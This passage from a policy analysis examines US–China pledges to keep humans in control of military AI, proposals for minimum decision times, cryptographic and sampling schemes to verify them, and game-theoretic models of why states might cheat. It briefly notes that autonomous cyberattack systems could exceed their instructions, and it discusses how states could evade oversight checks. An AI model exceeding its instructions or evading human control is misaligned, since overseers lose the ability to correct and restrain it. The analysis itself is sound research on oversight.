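Bessent described the understanding in three ways in the same interview, which AsiaOne quotes. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first would cover even routine decisions, such as which lorry to send for fuel. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and nobody has defined "major". Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

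In the Iran war, how often a person had to be involved depends on what counts as a major action. If the whole campaign was one major action, President Trump met the condition by ordering it, and software could then have chosen and struck every target without violating it. If each strike was a major action, a person had to be involved hundreds of times a day.

An operation's size is also a poor guide to its danger. Boarding a Chinese cargo ship would have been a small operation, but it could have started a crisis between two nuclear powers. A definition based on the target would work better, and could cover any use of force against the other country's ships, aircraft, territory or military networks, however small.

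"Involved" is just as vague. Bessent's wording covers an officer who approves each strike, one who approved a list of target types a month earlier, and one who watches a screen and can press a stop button. These officers have very different amounts of control.

### A two-second approval

Suppose targeting software recommends a strike and an officer approves it two seconds later. The strike would satisfy all of the statements because a person was involved and made the decision, even if the officer had approved 500 others the same way that morning. A president who took two seconds to accept a machine's advice to launch nuclear weapons would also comply with the Lima wording.

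Conversely, a weapon that waited ten minutes after choosing a target and then fired by itself would satisfy a ten-minute minimum decision time, but would break Bessent's rule if the action was major. An agreement that protects human judgement therefore has to specify both who decides and how long that person has.

The Lima wording has another gap, because it covers only the final decision. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, keeping a human "in the loop" in nuclear planning used to mean having a person "verify and analyze the information" from command systems and deal with technical faults, as well as decide on a launch. The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were doing this checking. A government could replace all such officers with software, leaving the president with nobody to ask whether a warning was real, and still keep its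 2024 promise as long as the president gave the order.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking control of nuclear weapons would be good but "does little" about unintended launches. Even when people formally remain in charge, errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems, and software can work faster than people can supervise it.

*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, comes closest to turning the Lima promise into a requirement about time. It argues that leaders must at least know which assessments AI produced, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have "the authority and time to disregard them". It does not propose a number of minutes. No government could guarantee a minimum time for a nuclear launch decision unless it also gave up launch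 on warning.

A minimum decision time would be easier to set for conventional strikes. For example, the two governments could agree that an officer must have the evidence for at least ten minutes before approving an AI-recommended strike on a building.

### The Brookings proposals

About two weeks before the Washington summit, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published more detailed ideas in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the paper. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The dialogue's work helps inform official talks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), but neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

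Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The rule would extend the Lima principle to a non-nuclear action that could lead to nuclear war.

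Jiang proposes explicitly banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protecting energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. Agreeing on a definition may take a long time. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams in the dialogue decided they each needed to write a glossary to understand what the other side meant.

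None of the proposals AsiaOne describes sets a waiting time, although the experts worry mainly about time. They warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. To address this, Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

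The last of those messages is in effect a request for time, which the other government could ignore. An agreement could require a fixed pause after it, such as 30 minutes without retaliation. An attacker might then send the message to gain half an hour, so the pause would have to be limited to incidents where waiting would do little harm. A cyber intrusion that had copied files but damaged nothing might qualify, but an attack that was shutting down warning radars would not.

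Thirty minutes might still be too short for China, whose officers need political approval to discuss a crisis. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January that settling on a response in Beijing "may take days if not longer".

The two sides' negotiators would also be mismatched. The arms control department in China's Foreign Ministry, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI, while several agencies share that responsibility in Washington. Chinese arms control officials may therefore find that their US counterparts are not in charge of the talks.

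### The Nobel laureates' declarations

Some of the most direct calls for more decision time have come from people who cannot grant it themselves. In July 2025, 80 years after the first nuclear test, an assembly of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago adopted a declaration on preventing nuclear war. According to the European Leadership Network, the declaration included specific proposals for maintaining human control and preserving decision time in a nuclear crisis.

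A second assembly met in Rome and adopted another declaration on 16 July 2026. More than 200 people attended, including laureates, policymakers and religious leaders. They called for longer decision timelines, better crisis communications and regular reviews of whether AI could manipulate nuclear forces or help someone seize control of them. They also wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command.

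The word "longer" at least addresses time, which the US–China statements do not. But the two governments would still have to agree on a length and a starting point, which diplomats failed to do in 1907. The word "reckless" in the treaty proposal has the same weakness as "major" in Bessent's account, since no government thinks its own use of AI is reckless.

The European Leadership Network wants states to start with voluntary exchanges about how they keep humans in control, and with measures that allow more time for nuclear decisions, including de-alerting, rather than wait for a treaty. It suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty discuss how their warning systems treat assessments made by AI. These five already meet regularly, and they include Russia, which the US–China statements do not cover.

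### Summits and UN votes

Support from Washington and Beijing for wider statements on military AI has shrunk. The main series of summits began in The Hague in 2023, where both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

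The Spanish text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training, but it set no minimum time for any decision. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, explained the reluctance to sign as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move fast. If that fear can stop states from signing a mild, non-binding text, it would be a much bigger obstacle to a rule that made them act more slowly.

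In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The resolution asked nuclear-armed states to affirm that humans would keep control. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already accepted the principle in Lima, so it probably objected to the UN setting the terms. The Trump administration opposes international governance of AI in general, and all nuclear powers are secretive about their command systems.

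In the same session, the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging progress on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia again voted against, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that the subject belongs with a group of experts in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a result.

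The Geneva group's 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon may operate. Like Senator Schiff's bill, such limits would set a latest time for an attack but no earliest time. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that by July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was urging a pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

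### Whether a vague pledge leads anywhere

Supporters of the Lima statement see it as a base to build on. Shanahan takes it as evidence of a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more broadly for confidence-building measures and suggests that even the United States and China could be interested in agreements on human involvement in early warning. Such agreements would be a useful next step because they would keep people involved in checking an alarm as well as in acting on it.

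Cold War history partly supports this. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline and, eight years later, agreed on which events required a message. But no later conference added a waiting period to the 1907 Hague convention, and the 1994 promise on missile targets never led to a limit on how fast either country could launch.

Critics worry that a pledge lets governments appear to have dealt with the problem without changing what they do. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the Lima statement an important point of agreement, but noted in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) found that both governments were still opaque about such integration almost a year after Lima. The Irregular Warfare Center's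 *The Algorithm and the Bomb* also covers Russia, and concludes that the three countries have not agreed on what meaningful human control is.

Events in the two years since Lima mostly support the critics. The subject has widened from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but the commitment has weakened from a sentence both governments published to one official's description of a conversation. Neither government has defined any terms or mentioned a length of time. China also has a growing reason to value speed. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited the AI-directed strikes on Iran.

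Even so, the pledges have not made either country less secure, and each government can hold the other to them. They would do harm if they became a reason to refuse anything more specific. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's account of Shenzhen into a joint text and define "major". That would not require either side to slow down, so if they cannot agree on it, they are unlikely to agree on a minimum decision time.

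## How compliance could be checked

Suppose the United States and China adopted a ten-minute wait for AI-recommended strikes on buildings. An inspector would have to establish three things:

- The wait happened, meaning that at least ten minutes passed between the officer opening the file and approving the strike.
- It applied to every covered decision, including any that officers made on equipment their government had not declared.
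- Nobody could switch it off once a war began.

### Why satellites and weapon counts are not enough

Arms inspectors normally check objects. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of ships that took years to build. They never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

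Inspectors have also used physical measurement to settle some harder cases. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI systems.

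Satellites cannot show whether an officer waited, and Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that even a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one. Counting strikes would not help either, because a uniform wait delays strikes without reducing their number.

### Sealed records of each decision

In 2013 two physicists proposed a way to prove after an attack that a person had ordered it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, with exceptions for some defences. Even those defences would have to hold fire to allow a human decision until safety required an automatic response. Their scheme for checking the ban has four steps:

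1. The operator's console saves what he saw, the commands he gave, a video of his hands on the controls, and codes that identify him and his commander. The state keeps this file.
2. A recorder called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the file and stores it with the time of the order.
3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the hash from the console. If the hash never arrived, or the weapon fired before the order, the order did not cause the shot.
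4. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits. If someone later questions an attack, the state produces the file and the inspectors check it against the hash.

A hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or make a second file that matches it. With a modern 256-bit hash, finding two matching files would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a number with 39 digits. A state can therefore hand over the hash while keeping the file secret, but cannot alter the file later without the inspectors noticing.

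Checking a minimum decision time would require the glass box to record when the officer opened the file as well as when he gave the order, but the state might tamper with the clock. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019), which describes a way to declare North Korean nuclear sites, suggests a solution. In its design, each record includes a random number from outsiders, which proves that the record was not made before they issued the number. The state adds a secret random number of its own so that a rival can't guess a short entry, such as a time and a place, by hashing every possibility until one matches.

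A treaty organisation could verify a minimum decision time without relying on a state's own clock. Suppose it publishes a new random number every minute. When an officer opens a target file at 14:00, the console immediately sends the organisation a hash of the opening record, which proves that the record existed by then. The approval record must contain the number published at 14:10, so it can't have been created earlier. Together, the two records prove that at least ten minutes passed between opening and approval, even if the state's clock is wrong.

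Timestamps prove only when records were made. An officer might have decided early and then waited for the minimum time to pass. Software might also have opened every file at midnight, so that all the waiting periods had ended by morning.

More recent work makes such logs harder to alter. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a prototype that Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov built for tracking nuclear warheads. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry for that warhead, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one and stays secure as long as either function does. Sealing an entry takes about 0.16 seconds.

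The prototype also produces zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a log entry obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the entry. A state could use them to prove that every approval in its log came at least ten minutes after the file was opened. Each proof took about 37 minutes on one rented server. At 1,000 strikes a day, a state would need about 26 such servers running continuously, which any large military could afford.

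None of this helps if the entries are false. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries keep accurate warhead records for their own benefit, because a misplaced warhead is dangerous. A military has much less need to know exactly how many minutes an officer spent on a file.

### Opening a sample of the log

Without zero-knowledge proofs, inspectors could ask the state to open some records chosen at random. If 5 per cent of the logged decisions broke the rule, the chance that 60 such records were all clean would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors would find at least one breach about 95 per cent of the time. For a large log, the total number of records makes almost no difference to this result.

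| Share of logged decisions that break the rule | Chance that 60 records include a breach | Records needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 95.4 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 45.3 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 5.8 per cent | 2,995 |

Random sampling can detect frequent violations but is likely to miss a rare one. If American officers rushed one strike on a Chinese ship and handled 9,999 other decisions properly, a random sample of 60 records would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of including the rushed strike. China would do better to request the record of that strike specifically.

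The calculation also works only if the log is complete and truthful. A state could cheat by making its fast decisions on an undeclared console. Philippe and colleagues faced the same problem with undeclared nuclear sites. In their scheme, the United States could name the coordinates of a suspicious place, and North Korea would then have to prove that its sealed declaration included the place or let inspectors visit.

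A state that had been attacked could similarly pick at random 60 of the strikes it had observed and ask the attacker for its records of them. If the attacker had left 5 per cent of all the observed strikes out of its log, the chance of finding at least one missing record would again be about 95 per cent. This works because a state usually knows where missiles have hit it. It would not work for operations the victim never noticed, such as many cyberattacks. During a war, it would also require a government to answer its enemy's questions, so it is more realistic after a single incident or once the fighting has stopped.

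### How quickly a state could remove the wait

Inspectors could examine the consoles and read the code that locks the approval button. But a state could update the software after they left, which Lamberth and Scharre point out is far quicker than building another missile. Gubrud and Altmann similarly worried that a state might make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous by flipping a software switch. They took some comfort in the fact that a potent autonomous weapon would need large-scale testing, which would be hard to hide. But a force used to a ten-minute timer would need hardly any testing to work without one.

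A device could monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change, but a routine update just before a conflict could look like preparation to cheat. Alternatively, states could build the timer that enforces the minimum decision time into a chip that nobody can rewrite.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a security processor that could report, for example, that a drone requires human approval. Aarne and Petrie call the military use of such chips quite speculative, and they list preventing a state from replacing the chips in wartime among the unsolved problems. If the processor can only report, the state can also stop the reports at any time.

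A processor that enforces the minimum decision time would be a stronger safeguard, but a military would fear that its rival had hidden a flaw in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, in a device that might lock if the processors' outputs differ. If weapons used such a device, each side could have a way to disable the other's weapons.

The table gives rough, illustrative estimates of how long it would take to remove a wait, assuming half an hour to replace each chip.

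| What imposes the wait | How the state removes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A standing order | Issues a new order | Minutes |
| A timer in networked software | Sends out an update | Minutes to hours |
| A chip in each of 20 consoles | Ten technicians replace the chips | 1 hour |
| A chip in each of 5,000 drones | 100 technicians replace the chips | 25 hours |
| Missiles stored 100 kilometres from their launchers | Crews load, drive and fit them | Several hours or more |

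A chip in each weapon enforces a minimum decision time much better than a chip in each console, because a modern targeting cell needs few consoles and a state could keep unrestricted ones hidden.

### Delays that inspectors can see

Inspectors can check whether a state stores its missiles apart from their launchers by confirming that the launchers are empty, sealing the storeroom door and leaving a camera running. For AI weapons in general, Lamberth and Scharre similarly recommend limiting features that outsiders can observe, such as size and payload, even when the real worry is the software. Several Cold War treaties did this by limiting whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

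Distance can also impose a delay. If a ship's missiles can fly 300 nautical miles and the ship stays 600 miles from a rival's coast, it needs ten hours at 30 knots to come within range. The rival could check the ship's distance by satellite, without access to the ship's computers.

But a physical delay applies only to the first attack. Once the ship is within range, an officer could approve the next 50 strikes in two seconds each. The restriction would also apply to strikes planned without AI, so it would limit a navy more than the agreement was meant to. And, as with verified de-alerting, a rival would learn when a force was not ready to fight.

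### What reaction times reveal

A rival could also look for breaches by timing the other side's strikes. Suppose a ten-minute rule also covered mobile launchers, and one left its shelter at 14:00. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour from 100 kilometres away hit it at 14:12. The flight took 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so the attacker must have fired by 14:05:20. If nobody could have seen the launcher before 14:00, the attacker broke the rule.

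This test can prove a breach but not compliance. If the missile had arrived at 14:30, the officer might have waited the full ten minutes, or he might have approved the strike in two seconds and then waited for an aircraft. The victim also might not know whether AI had recommended the target. The test reveals nothing about a strike on a building, because the attacker could have opened the file weeks earlier.

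Exercises give even weaker evidence, because a military that knows its rival is watching can slow its decisions during the exercise. Under the 1972 naval agreement, a captain could see a dangerous manoeuvre as it happened, but a state checking a minimum decision time would have to use the time a missile landed to infer whether an officer had waited long enough.

### The conflict between openness and secrecy

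Militaries would be least willing to hand over the records that would best prove compliance. An image of what the officer saw could reveal how well a sensor works and at what range. The software's confidence scores could reveal which disguises fool it. A sudden increase in hashes might warn a rival that an attack was coming. The state could hide this by sending the same number of hashes every hour, adding dummy hashes when needed. Inspectors could instead collect the hashes on visits, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed, but they might then discover a breach months late.

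Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason arms control is rare. In their mathematical model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum chance of detection. But more monitoring also reveals more about how to defeat the monitored state, which sets a maximum. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if deterring a breach required a 60 per cent chance of detection, but anything above 40 per cent would expose a country's air defences, the two sides could not agree on any level of monitoring.

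In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected his life, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

Better-designed inspections can reduce the conflict between checking compliance and protecting military secrets. In the INF negotiations, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. Its solution included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

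The equivalent for a decision log would be to open only the two times in each record. That would protect the sensor data, but inspectors would not learn whether the officer had any evidence to look at during the ten minutes. If both governments trusted a neutral organisation, it could read the whole record and report only whether the state had complied.

Advances in AI could also make harmless-looking data more revealing, so a state has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records with future software as well as today's. Daley (2026) gives this warning in *Proving the Negative* about monitoring the computing used to train AI models, but it applies here too. He wants a monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side see what the inspectors kept. He accepts that this may not work against a hostile government.

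Governments cannot work out mathematically how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Governments could haggle in the same way over how many decision logs to check. If 5 per cent of the records contained a breach, checking 30 instead of 60 would lower the chance of finding at least one breach from 95 to 79 per cent.

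### Whether an agreement needs strong verification

Many arms control agreements have included no checks on compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, making this the largest of the paper's four groups. The other groups were treaties with independent verification, treaties in which states report on themselves, and treaties that provide only for consultation. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

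Wan and colleagues call treaties without oversight fragile. However, their figures, from a two-day research event, describe what the treaties require and don't measure how well states obeyed them.

Some agreements without verification have held up well. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. A supporter of a minimum decision time could argue that it does not need inspectors either.

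That argument is strongest where speed matters little. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, and few armies needed blinding lasers to win. Neither country could check the 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles at each other, but both gave up almost nothing by making it. A state would also lose little by waiting ten minutes before striking a building, so it would have little reason to break that rule. It could lose much more by waiting to fire at a mobile launcher, and none of the methods above could reassure a worried rival during a war.

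Restraints in war have sometimes lasted because each side feared the other would respond in kind. James Morrow, whom Lamberth and Scharre cite, studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that this reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

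Reciprocity depends on each side seeing what the other does. Nobody outside the room can see an officer approve a strike after eight minutes instead of ten, whereas everyone could see bombs falling on London. A single accidental breach would therefore be unlikely to destroy an agreement on decision time. But daily violations might also never draw a response, and a state that obeyed the rule could not easily prove it to a suspicious rival.

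Even clear evidence of a breach may not lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government tends to avoid confronting violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A government could easily ignore three rushed approvals in a sample of 60, especially if none had led to people being killed by mistake.

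## Why a state might cheat, and when waiting is safe

Even a state that could rush its strikes without consequences would need a reason to do it, and two small games show when it has one. In each game, two rivals have agreed on a minimum decision time. Each then chooses, without knowing what the other will do, whether to wait or act fast.

### Two games

The payoffs measure how well a state does in one round, such as a single crisis or a week of patrols.

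| This state | Its rival | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 3 | 3 |
| Acts fast | Waits | 4 | 2 |
| Waits | Acts fast | 0 | 0 |
| Acts fast | Acts fast | 1 | 1 |

When both sides wait, each has time to check its targets and gets a payoff of 3. Acting fast lowers a state's payoff by 2 because the state makes more mistakes, such as shooting down its own aircraft or starting a fight it did not want. If both act fast, neither gains an advantage, so each is left with 1. A state that waits while its rival acts fast loses 3 because the rival hits its forces before it can respond.

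The games differ only in how much a state gains by being the only fast one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lead is worth 3, which more than outweighs the harm from mistakes, so the lone fast side gets 4. In the stag hunt, the lead is worth only 1, so the lone fast side gets 2.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a state always does better by cheating. A state that acts fast gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival acts fast. Both therefore act fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

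The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each may be tempted to leave and catch a hare. Here a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to wait. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average and acting fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is therefore at least as good when p is 50 per cent or more. At 70 per cent, for example, waiting is worth 2.1 and acting fast 1.7.

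### Which game two rivals are in

A lead of a few minutes matters most when an early strike destroys forces that the other side cannot replace, such as aircraft parked at a few bases or warships within missile range of each other. It matters little when the target is a headquarters building, or forces so dispersed that most of them survive to hit back.

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, borrows a similar test from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who asked whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell a rival's offensive weapons from its defensive ones. The most dangerous case is when attackers have the advantage and states can't tell the weapons apart. Sacks fears that autonomous weapons fit this case, partly because Washington and Beijing keep their designs secret. That judgement is too broad to cover every AI-assisted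 strike, since attackers have a much bigger advantage in a missile battle at sea than in a campaign against buildings.

The rivals' payoffs may also differ. If one state would get 4 by cheating and the other only 2, the first has a reason to act fast, and the second, knowing this, has to act fast as well. Germany was in the first state's position when it refused a waiting treaty because it relied on mobilising faster than its neighbours. An agreement therefore depends on both sides seeing little value in acting faster than the other.

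### Fear of the other side's fear

Two states in a stag hunt may both want to wait and still end up attacking. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how this could happen even between rational states. A small chance that one side will attack gives the other a reason to attack first, and knowing this makes the first side more nervous. Schelling called this buildup of fear a "multiplier" effect.

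Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has already decided to break the rule. That leaves a 70 per cent chance that Beijing wants to wait, so Washington should wait too. But Beijing may have doubts about Washington. If Washington thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a Beijing that wants to wait will act fast anyway, the chance that Beijing actually waits falls to 47 per cent. Washington should then act fast, which would confirm any fears Beijing had.

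The race to put nuclear warheads back on alert works the same way, and faster weapons could strengthen the fear. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, argues in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden, crippling attack. Merely deploying such weapons in a crisis could push the other side to strike first.

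A state may therefore be safer if its rival can see that it is not about to attack. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* reproduces a passage in which Schelling credits the physicist Leo Szilard with the paradoxical idea that a government might want to give foreign spies immunity, because only they could convince their own leaders that it was not preparing a surprise attack. A government that really observes a minimum decision time has a similar reason to let its rival check.

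### When the game repeats

Rivals usually face each other many times, so a state that cheats now may suffer for it later. Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and a breach stays hidden for k rounds. After that, the victim permanently stops waiting, and both sides act fast in every later round.

Whether a state gains by cheating depends on d, the weight its government puts on the next round compared with the current one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff one round after that is worth 2.43.

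A state that always waits gets 3 + 3d + 3d<sup>2</sup> and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A cheater gets 4 in each of the first k rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to (4 − 3d<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − d). Waiting is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d<sup>k</sup>, or d<sup>k</sup> ≥ 1/3.

| Rounds before the rival discovers the breach (k) | Smallest d at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
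| 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.96 |

A cheater gains 1 in each round before discovery and loses 2 in each round afterwards, so a government that cares about the future will wait even if its rival would be slow to detect cheating. If a round lasts a month and d is 0.99, a state gains from cheating only if the breach stays hidden for more than nine years. This assumes the rival responds once it discovers the breach, which governments do not always do.

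### Why the rule is weakest when a war starts

The weight d depends on both a government's patience and how likely it thinks a next round on the same terms is. A government that is planning to attack tomorrow, or expects its rival to, may see only a 30 per cent chance that the agreement will survive. In that case d cannot be above 0.3, and the government does better by cheating, even if its rival would discover the cheating after one round.

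Rounds also become shorter in a war. In peacetime little may change in a month, so monthly inspections would reveal a breach after about one round. In a war the military balance can shift every day, so the same inspections could take 30 rounds to reveal it. For waiting to be the better choice, d would then have to be at least 0.96 from one day to the next.

The reward for cheating can also grow. If destroying the enemy's aircraft on the ground raised the payoff for being the only fast side from 4 to 10, d would have to be at least 0.78 to deter a breach discovered after one round, and at least 0.95 to deter one discovered after five.

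Each government can work out that its rival faces the same pressures, so a state that would prefer to wait has more reason to expect an attack. Schelling's multiplier is therefore most dangerous at this point. A minimum decision time is much more likely to hold during the patrols, exercises and close encounters that come before a war, and it could still be valuable then if it stopped a mistake from starting one.

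### What the two militaries believe about speed

Nobody has measured these payoffs, but official documents and military writing give some idea of what each side expects to gain. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Pete Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins", ordered them to treat cycle times and adoption rates as decisive, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

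Most of the strategy concerns how quickly the military adopts AI. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive internal rules that slow AI projects. He used the "speed wins" slogan in a speech at SpaceX while promoting a team meant to clear such obstacles, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

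A force could adopt a new model in 30 days and still wait ten minutes before each strike. But one of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Its managers must report on cycle times every month, which would give them an incentive to treat any compulsory wait as a failure.

Chinese strategy, as Sacks summarises it, stresses seizing the initiative early, often by escalating quickly in several areas before the enemy can react. The aim is a *fait accompli*, a gain that the other side would have to fight a larger war to reverse. The Chinese military's interest in machine speed dates back to at least 2016, when its news site published an article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, one of the writers who discussed AI and the battlefield "singularity".

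But Sacks also describes a Chinese theory of victory that depends on controlling how far a conflict escalates. That gives Beijing a reason to want some decisions to stay slow, so that commanders have time to prevent escalation they don't want.

These sources are evidence of what people in the two militaries believe, and those beliefs may be wrong. Thousands of rapid American strikes, for example, did not stop Iran from hitting US forces months later. But a mistaken belief is enough to cause cheating. A government that expects to get 4 by acting fast will act fast, even if it would really get 2.

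### Evidence that speed can backfire

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, addressed this problem in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". His talk on the subject focused on autonomous weapons' faster operation and reduced human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. At an event covered in NTI's *Risky Business*, he pointed out that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner or make it lose sooner.

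Fear of a quick defeat could affect nuclear decisions too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz warns that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly might adopt launch on warning or authorize local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. A lead in conventional speed can therefore make the other side's nuclear forces more dangerous, which lowers the value of the lead.

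*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, gives the results of a war game about autonomous forces. Players used their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The way players used the settings suggests that a government might switch off its minimum decision time to look determined, and that its rival might then think an attack was coming.

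Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory. One war game can show how a crisis might escalate, but not how often that would happen. The players also risked nothing and had to imagine how future machines would behave. To measure the effect of a wait, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without a wait. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical that AI will destabilise crises, noting that researchers have done little to test such claims.

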